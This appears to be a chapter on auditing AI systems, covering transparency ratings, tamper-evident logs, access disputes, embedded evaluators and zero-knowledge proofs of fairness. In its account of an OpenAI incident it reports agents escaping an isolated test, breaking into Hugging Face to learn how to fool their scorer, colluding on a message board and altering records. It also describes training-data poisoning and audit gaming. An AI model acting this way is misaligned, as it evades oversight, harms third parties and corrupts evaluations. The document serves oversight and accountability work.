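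Signatures are harder to manage if users can adjust the rules. Charisi and colleagues think a care robot might offer a few preset options, such as more or less privacy. The regulator would then have to approve each preset, and the recorder would have to log which one was active. A signature also doesn't stop people from exploiting rules they have read or worked out. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who learn that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it.

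### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard for grading how much a system reveals, and to whom. The final version is Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains an earlier draft, which has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and an assessor decides whether the system has the feature each level requires.

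For accident investigators, a robot reaches level 1 if it can record and play back the situation around it. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements. At level 3, the log must follow an established standard and include the robot's main decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log.

Suppose a certification body is rating a care robot like ALMI. The maker supplies its specification, its test reports, a simulation of the robot, and a certificate under ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. It withholds the source code and the recordings used to train the speech recogniser. The table applies the draft's requirements for certifiers, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues describe and use them in their examples.

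| Level for certifiers | What the maker must provide | Does the care robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A specification and evidence of how the maker verified and validated the robot | Yes |
| 2 | Safety certification, with descriptions of the system and its validation | Yes |
| 3 | A high-level model, such as a simulation | Yes |
| Higher levels | Source code, everything needed to repeat the checks, and details of the training data | No |

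The robot therefore gets a 3. With the simulation, the certifier could stage a fall just before a smoke alarm and see whether the robot calls for help. She could not confirm that the simulation matches the product, or find out whether the recogniser's training data included anyone with slurred speech. The rating reflects how much she can examine, not how well the robot behaves. A robot that ignored every refusal could also get a 3, and checking it against ISO 13482 would not reveal the problem because the standard covers safety hazards but not ethical ones.

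A maker should choose its target levels according to the harm its product could do. Winfield, Booth and colleagues think level 3 for accident investigators is enough for a hospital cleaning robot that has few behaviours and does not learn. The case for level 4 is stronger for a care robot that sometimes overrides its user's wishes, because an investigator would need to know why it did so.

Buyers should ask for the ratings on all five scales. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, and level 1 for users requires only a manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances. A robot with such a manual but no log could therefore comply. Winfield, Booth and colleagues themselves say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading.

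### What investigators need from an AI agent

A software agent needs a log even more than a robot does, because the same request can produce different actions on different days. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to collect first. The table lists the main items in that order but omits the contents of computer memory, which investigators can rarely recover.

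| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model received: the user's request, the company's standing instructions and any retrieved documents | Whether someone planted an instruction | It usually disappears after the request unless software saves it |
| Tool calls in transit, such as a payment order and the bank's reply | What the agent tried to do and what happened | Something must capture them at the time |
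| Logs of requests and responses | What the agent was asked and which model answered | The company may never have switched logging on |
| The store of documents the agent searches | Whether someone corrupted an entry | Staff keep updating it |
| The agent's saved memory and history of tool calls | How earlier events led to later actions | Not all agent software keeps it |
| Weights and training data | Whether the behaviour came from training | The model's developer usually holds them |

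The last row contains the most durable and often the most revealing evidence, but the people who first notice the harm can seldom get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm using the assistant has the prompts, documents and tool calls. It finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and the checks on transactions ran as configured. The model's developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the harm was systematic but not what caused it, and by then the developer has updated the model.

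To deal with such updates, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each behaviour to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not define such a record. Even with a perfect record, the behaviour might not recur when investigators repeat the request, because models' outputs are partly random. Investigators may have to repeat the request many times and report how often the behaviour recurs. If they cannot query the model, as METR and Redwood Research could not with the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, they have to rely much more on the logs.

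### Keeping the log safe from the system

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to delete or rewrite files, including its own log. An agent told to free up disk space might delete the log as clutter, without intending to deceive anyone. Attackers have a clearer motive to tamper with records. In a RoboTIPS exercise in June 2023, a virus had changed how a toy robot dog behaved, and the investigators used the robot's recorder to help find the cause. A more carefully designed virus would have altered the records as well.

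The draft standard for robots offers little protection against tampering with records. It allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, which stops the recorder from interfering with the robot but doesn't stop the robot from interfering with the recorder. Each record also has a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the checksum is non-cryptographic, so someone who altered a record could easily calculate a new one to match.

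A stronger method is to link the records with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data. Each fingerprint covers the new record and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes record 50, fingerprint 50 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all of those fingerprints, so the system should regularly send its latest one to an outsider, such as the auditor. After that, the auditor can detect any change to the earlier records. She can't learn what the records contain from the fingerprints, so she has to ask to see the records themselves.

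The fingerprints do not show that a record was true or complete when it was written, so a program separate from the agent should write the log. If every payment must pass through a gateway that the agent cannot alter, the gateway can record each one regardless of what the agent reports. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators also hash evidence when they collect it and document every transfer, but this protects the evidence only from that point on.

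### Why a model's explanation is weaker evidence

A user who wants to know why an agent made a payment will probably ask it. The model writes its answer as new text after the payment, and that answer may have little to do with what caused the payment, just as the hiring models' stated reasons did not reveal their bias. Charisi and colleagues add that a complex system may weigh a million features, so any explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of them. They say such an explanation must be either a partly inaccurate simplification or "a complete lie".

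The gateway's log, by contrast, shows the amount, recipient account and time of a payment, whether or not the agent mentions it, but not why the payment was made. The agent's explanation can still suggest a cause to test. If the agent says that it acted on an email, an investigator can check whether the email was in the material the model received, then repeat the request without it. If the agent still makes the payment, the email was probably not the cause.

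Explanations from a robot with written rules are more reliable, provided the program that makes each decision also records the reason. The robot could then answer "why did you just do that?", an ability that earns level 3 for users under IEEE 7001. To answer from its recorder, the robot would have to read data back, and Winfield, van Maris and colleagues note that this breaks their rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder. Giving the robot a separate copy of the data to read would avoid the problem.

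### What the records cost

A care robot's recorder may capture visitors, carers and neighbours who never agreed to it. Pepper, for instance, has two cameras and four microphones. The maker of a cleaning robot can leave personal data out of the log, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues assume in their example, but a care robot's most important evidence is often personal. If the robot stored a user's spoken reply only as the text "yes" or "no", an investigator could not tell whether the recogniser had misheard a user with slurred speech. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues would ideally keep both the sound and the text. A maker could limit the intrusion by keeping sound only from the minutes around a fall or an emergency call, and encrypting it so the robot's owner could not listen to it.

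Images take up most of the storage. In the draft standard's example, each image is 307,200 bytes. A robot that saves one every ten seconds produces about 2.7 gigabytes a day and would fill a 64-gigabyte memory card in a little over three weeks. That is manageable for one robot, but a company that copied the images from 10,000 robots to its own servers would have to store another 27 terabytes a day, and a break-in there would pose a much greater risk to privacy.

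Records can also expose a product's design. Charisi and colleagues expect manufacturers to treat the way a robot reaches ethical decisions as proprietary, although lawyers and expert witnesses would need to understand it after an accident. An agent's logs may contain customers' messages and the company's standing instructions, which competitors could copy. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, want makers to be able to explain a system's decisions without giving away sensitive algorithms. Storing the decisions and reasons separately from the code that produces them makes this easier, because an investigator can then read them without also receiving the code.

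## Why access is refused or restricted

A company can keep excellent logs and still refuse to show them to an examiner. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that nothing required OpenAI to make so much public when it let outsiders investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Developers have several reasons for withholding access, and how good each reason is depends on the kind of access an auditor wants.

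### What a developer could lose

Companies most often refuse or restrict access to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The trade-secret argument applies mainly to outside-the-box material, since black-box access reveals little that a paying customer could not discover. Outsiders can rarely judge whether a particular secret deserves protection, because they would have to see it first. The argument is plausible for a training method that took years to develop, but weaker for a care robot's ethical rules, which a rival could largely work out by buying a robot and testing how it responds to staged falls.

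Developers also worry that someone will use a model's outputs to copy it. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca to imitate one of OpenAI's, using 52,000 examples that cost less than $500 to generate. But any customer can attempt this, and an auditor who sends a few thousand queries adds little to the risk.

Simple models are another matter, particularly if the auditor has grey-box access. Suppose a lender estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay from 20 details about her, using logistic regression, a common formula:

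log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

Each query that returns an exact *p* gives one equation in the formula's 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen applications are enough to recover the formula. If the lender returns only "approved" or "rejected", copying takes many more queries and gives an approximation. A lender therefore has a good reason to withhold exact scores, and an auditor who only wants to compare approval rates doesn't need them.

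Only white-box access creates a risk that a model's weights will leak. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Nobody can recall weights once they have spread like that. But Meta gave copies to many people, whereas an auditor does not need one. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights.

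Protecting users' personal data is a stronger reason to restrict access. In 2014, an academic at Cambridge University used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A care robot's recordings would be even more intimate. This reason applies to logs and training data, but much less to tests that use invented users. An auditor can often work with a sample from which the company has removed names, but it is hard to make a voice recording anonymous without losing the slurred speech she needs to hear.

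Lastly, an audit can create legal exposure. If an auditor writes that a hiring program disadvantages women, a rejected applicant may use the report in court, and the company can no longer claim that it didn't know. Every kind of access carries this risk, including black-box access. It is hard to know how often the risk leads companies to refuse, since a company that declines an audit on its lawyers' advice has no reason to announce it. Of the reasons for refusing access, this one deserves the least public sympathy, because the legal risk is greatest when the system is doing harm.

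### What auditors object to

Auditors mostly accept that some secrets need protection, but they object that the developer decides which ones, and often also what they may investigate, how long they have and what they may publish.

Auditors also have secrets, chiefly their test questions. An auditor who tests a model through its owner's interface must send the company those questions in readable form. Giving her the weights to run herself would keep the questions private, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that this almost never happens with the most capable models. Cryptographic methods may eventually protect both sides' secrets.

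An auditor who works without the company's permission avoids its conditions but may lose her account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had shared through a browser extension. The company cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Privacy can therefore be a good reason to restrict access in general without justifying a particular refusal. Many services' terms of use also forbid fake accounts and automated queries. Matched-pair tests may need both, so an auditor who runs them may risk a lawsuit.

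An auditor paid by the company she audits can lose her next contract by writing a harsh report. Refusing payment does not make her fully independent, because she may still need the company to give her access again.

### Six days at OpenAI

All these issues came up in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior.

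*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators did and the terms they accepted. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood, worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and then noted that it was incomplete, the company invited them back twice in August for two days each time, bringing the total to six days.

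The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary (2026), posted under the same title as the report, both give the period as only 7 to 13 July. The full report explains that the earlier days were in scope, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

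The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They were trying to find out from Hugging Face how that program worked.

This evidence came from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, some of them duplicates, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 messages at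 random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Agents had altered some of the records, and the investigators could not rule out alterations they had missed.

The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution for a model that had just broken into another company. But it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from rerunning a task with one detail changed, such as making the task possible to complete, to see whether the agent still cheated.

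Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days. Each would have had to read about 70 a day, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). So they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but doubted that they would have noticed. An auditor with more time, or with a comparable model from another developer, could have checked a sample of these analyses.

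### How independent was the report?

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted.

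Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and changed emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with developers and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

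In a comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader argues from these admissions that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that no other industry would call such a report independent. If OpenAI disliked the findings, it could refuse access next time or stop providing free credits.

The comment is right about the incentives but probably goes too far in dismissing the report. When the investigators criticised the first sets of data, OpenAI supplied more. The investigators also published findings that embarrass the company and told readers where redactions affected the text. These terms were better than some METR had accepted before. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

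The scope was a bigger limitation than the redactions. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the incident, whether its planned remedies were adequate, and how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

Some of the most important facts about the company's conduct are in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day. OpenAI says there that in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software that hosted the board. It fixed several weaknesses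 and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, and it says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But the investigators who published their own report had no mandate to ask why staff let the evaluation continue, even though that decision fell within the agreed dates. Their report provides good evidence of what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI handled the danger competently.

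### The offers of September 2026

Within weeks of that report, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the access of an employee. Researchers call such people embedded evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

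On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out conditions for embedding evaluators in companies in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to receive pay that does not depend on their findings. Companies should not own the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to a company's board and should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding. The forum's members include METR and other groups that do this kind of work, so they have an interest in companies accepting embedded evaluators. That interest is no reason to reject the conditions, since most of them would make an evaluator harder to influence.

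Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of them, the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly give companies such a delay so that criminals do not learn of a flaw before it is repaired. The delay makes less sense for a finding that cannot help an attacker, such as a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules.

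Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted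 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing but cannot check whether the evidence supports the estimate.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these pilots. The table compares the letter's conditions with the terms of two of these arrangements.

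| | What the letter's signatories want | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Several organisations with different expertise | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time people for eleven weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
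| Talking to employees | Candid conversations, one to one | About fifteen interviews | Conversations, with limits on publishing what employees say |
| What the company may redact | Only certain sensitive information, and only for a time | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may reveal about the limits | The terms, their access and their methods | Whether the findings depended on redacted information | How redactions affect the conclusions |

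The limits on quoting employees could be the most restrictive of OpenAI's terms. According to Mowshowitz, if an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over some of the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

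The four pilots differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may be useful, but it is not much like a third-party audit.

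NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share Mowshowitz's view that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord on outside evaluation. It is still a clear advance on six days of access to one incident. The first evaluators' reports, once published, should make it clearer whether the programme will grow into employee-level access.

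Even with full access, evaluators embedded with a company's engineers for months may come to share their assumptions or hope to work there. The company can also end the arrangement or ignore the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Placing a few evaluators at the largest AI companies also will not help someone who wants to examine a care robot or a lender's program.

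### Safe harbours and who pays

Uninvited outsiders could benefit from a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds for AI. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers so that the company does not choose who evaluates it.

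A safe harbour would have helped the researchers at New York University, but a researcher with a protected account still has only black-box access. The company's promise does not bind prosecutors, or other people whose data the researcher might collect. Companies do need some way to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers, but a company that alone decides what counts as good faith could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it dislikes.

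Under pooled funding, companies contribute to a common fund, and someone else chooses the auditors and pays them. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

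The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the pool. Random assignment and rechecking may have mattered as much. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier to repeat than searching a language model for hidden objectives. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, takes a similar view of embedded evaluators, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

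The plants in Gujarat had to admit an auditor. AI companies mostly do not have to, and a pooled fund cannot change that. METR refuses payment for these assessments, yet its staff still had to consider whether a harsh report would make companies less willing to invite outsiders. A fund could at least pay for computing, so that investigators would not need $400,000 in credits from the company they are investigating, and could keep auditors in business after a company denies them access.

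Compulsory audits can also fail if they cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on auditing hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A list of questions negotiated between a company and its evaluators carries the same risk. Before relying on the answers, a reader should find out who wrote the list and what the evaluators asked for but did not get.

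## Proving a property without revealing the model

A lender can prove that its model meets a fairness bound without showing the model to anyone. It needs two cryptographic tools. A commitment binds the lender to a specific model or dataset without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### From a sealed model to a proved decision

Suppose the lender claims that its approval rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. An auditor could check this as follows:

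1. She and the lender agree on the measure, the limit and the kind of applicant that the claim covers.
2. The lender publishes a commitment to its model.
3. The auditor sends the lender a set of test applications.
4. The lender runs the sealed model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the gap is within the limit. If the proof is valid, the auditor signs the commitment.
5. With each later decision, the lender sends the applicant another proof, which shows that the decision came from the model behind the signed commitment.

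If the model approves *a*₁ of the *n*₁ men in the test data and *a*₂ of the *n*₂ women, the lender has to prove in step 4 that:

Δ = |*a*₁/*n*₁ − *a*₂/*n*₂| ≤ 0.05

The auditor learns that this holds. She does not learn the two approval rates, or which applicants the model approved.

The commitment is a short string, *c* = Commit(*h*; ρ), which the lender calculates from its model *h* and a random number ρ. It has to be *hiding*, so that *c* reveals nothing about the model. If the lender left out ρ, a rival could commit to her own guess at the model and see whether the strings matched. The commitment also has to be *binding*, so that the lender cannot find a second model that fits the same *c*. This stops the lender from passing an audit with one model and using another on its customers. The probes described earlier caught substituted answers only some of the time, but a lender that swapped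 models could not produce a valid proof for step 5. Someone has to check these proofs, and few loan applicants will, so the job would probably fall to a banking app or a consumer group.

### How a proof can hide its subject

A proof system for audits needs three properties. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true and both sides follow the protocol, the auditor accepts the proof. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, a cheating company has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor. *Zero knowledge* means that the auditor learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

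It may seem impossible to have all three. A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 does it for a single secret number, *w*. Everyone knows a number *g* and the value *y* = *g*ʷ. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work back from *y* to *w*. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends *a* = *g*ʳ. The verifier replies with a random number *c*. The prover answers with *s* = *r* + *cw*, and the verifier checks that:

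*g*ˢ = *a* × *y*ᶜ

A prover who knows *w* always passes, because *g*ˢ is *g*ʳ multiplied by *c* copies of *g*ʷ. A prover who does not know *w* can prepare for at most one value of *c*, because correct answers to two different values, with the same *a*, would let them calculate *w*. The answer *s* reveals nothing about *w*, because the random *r* masks it.

A proof about a neural network has the same parts, but the secret is a large set of weights and the statement covers every calculation the network performs. Zhong and colleagues, for example, prove the multiplications and additions with one technique and use lookup tables for the other functions. They also convert the network's decimals into whole numbers, because most proof systems cannot handle decimals.

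Zero knowledge only prevents the proof from leaking information about the model. A rival could still copy a simple model by studying the lender's decisions. An auditor could also work out the exact gap by asking for proofs of many different limits on it.

### What the fairness systems can prove

Researchers have built several systems of this kind, and they prove quite different things.

Shamsabadi and colleagues designed Confidential-PROFITT in 2023 for decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of simple questions. A company uses the method to prove that it trained its tree by a procedure that limits how well each question separates people by race or sex. FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues, certifies for one applicant at a time that a small neural network would treat similar people alike. OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, checks group fairness on a sample of the decisions a company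 has sent to customers. FairZK calculates a limit on unfairness without running the model on test cases. It uses the model's weights and some summary figures about the applicants, so an auditor has to make sure that those figures are right.

PANDA, the 2026 system by Zhong and colleagues, proves that no small change to an input *x*₀ can alter the decision. If the network gives *x*₀ the decision *d*, and *f* is the score it gives each possible decision, the company proves for each alternative *t* that:

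for every *x* within a distance ε of *x*₀: *f*ₜ(*x*) ≤ *f*_d(*x*)

The network's activation functions are curves, which are awkward to reason about. PANDA therefore uses an existing method, CROWN, that encloses each curve between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the network layer by layer. Like invariants in software proofs, good lines are slow to find but easy to check. The company searches for them privately and then proves only that they are valid, which takes four simple inequalities per curve. Since the lines only approximate the curves, a network that has the property may still fail to get a certificate.

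| System | What the company proves | Scale and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | It trained a decision tree by a fairness-limiting procedure | Under two minutes on standard datasets such as COMPAS |
| FairProof | The model treats people similar to this applicant alike | Networks of about 100 parameters |
| OATH | Past decisions meet a group fairness limit | Networks with tens of millions of parameters |
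| FairZK | The weights imply a limit on unfairness | 47 million parameters, in just under six minutes |
| PANDA | No small change to this input alters the decision | 2.9 million parameters, in five minutes, with ten seconds to check |

The times are not directly comparable because FairZK's six minutes cover a whole model, while PANDA's five cover one input. A lender would need about 35 days on one machine to produce a PANDA certificate for each of 10,000 applicants. The company does most of this computation, which is appropriate because an auditor can then check the results on an ordinary computer.

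### How far proofs for language models have come

Proving how a company trained a large language model is not yet feasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier, and training takes a great many steps. Its own method proves only how the finished model performs.

In their protocol, the auditor first chooses a score and the range she will accept. The company commits to its weights, and only then does the auditor choose her test texts. The company proves what score the committed model gets on them. For a fairness check, the score could be the difference between the model's average error on texts about one group and on texts about another:

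*v* = L(θ; S₀) − L(θ; S₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, S₀ and S₁ for the two sets of texts, and L for the error. Only this last formula changes between kinds of audit, so the same method could check for toxic replies or memorised personal data.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with texts of 512 tokens. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These figures are sums of timings for the main components of the calculation, not measurements of a complete audit. If each test case took 131 seconds, the 1,540 cases that an auditor needs to measure a gap to within five points would take about 56 hours. That is practical for an occasional audit, but proving every reply from a busy chatbot would probably be impractical.

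The company also proves its claim about a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to whole numbers, so if customers use the original, the auditor has to ask how closely the two agree. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs a promising approach for evaluations and proofs of training, but listed them as a research priority rather than a tool auditors can use today.

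### Fresh data and a model fixed beforehand

A valid proof can still mislead an auditor. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, published in July 2026, Carter Luck, Olive Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues show that a provider who knows the test data in advance can pass an audit with a model that lacks the property. One model passed with a score of over 99% on the audit data but scored under 30% on new cases of the same kind.

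The cryptography works as intended in such cases. What goes wrong is the statement that the company proves. Most schemes prove that a model *h* passes a test *f* on one particular dataset, S:

*f*(*h*, S) = 1

An auditor wants to know how the model will treat people who are not in S. If D is the population that those people come from, she needs something closer to this:

P( *f*(*h*, S′) = 1 ) > *p*, for a new sample S′ from D

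The definition of a sound proof does not let her infer one statement from the other. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these, including Confidential-PROFITT, were clearly vulnerable. The audits in the other three were not described fully enough for a firm verdict, but the plans involved public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. FairProof and OATH were not vulnerable, but both keep checking the model while it is in use, so they depend on the company and its customers continuing to take part.

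The remedy is for the company to fix its model and publish the commitment before it can learn anything about the test data. The auditor then draws a fresh sample that is independent of both the model and its training data. Both conditions are necessary. If an auditor waited for the commitment but then used a public benchmark, the company might well have trained on it already. Luck and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a model that passes also has the property in the wider population, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate. The result holds for accuracy, fairness and other properties, and applying it could repair some of the schemes they reviewed.

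This rules out some common auditing practices. Companies that audit a supplier's model typically show the supplier the test data without ensuring that the model is finished first. Keeping most of the data secret isn't enough, because a supplier that knows even a small part of it may be able to cheat. The auditor also can't rely on a statistical comparison of the training and test data to detect cheating. She can't reuse a test set once the supplier has seen it, so a new version of the model needs a new commitment and new test data.

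Fresh data costs money. To support a claim that the true gap is at most five points, the auditor could require a measured gap of at most 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. That takes about 3,070 people in each group. For a measure such as demographic parity, she could use people who apply for loans after the commitment date, since nobody could have trained the model on them. For a measure that depends on who repays, she would have to wait much longer.

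### Keeping the tests secret as well

In the zero-knowledge protocol, the company eventually sees the test data. This is tolerable for loan applications, but less so for questions about weapons or hacking, which an auditor may want to reuse and keep secret. *Hashmarks* (2023) offers a partial solution for sensitive subjects with a testing protocol that limits what developers can learn about the correct answers.

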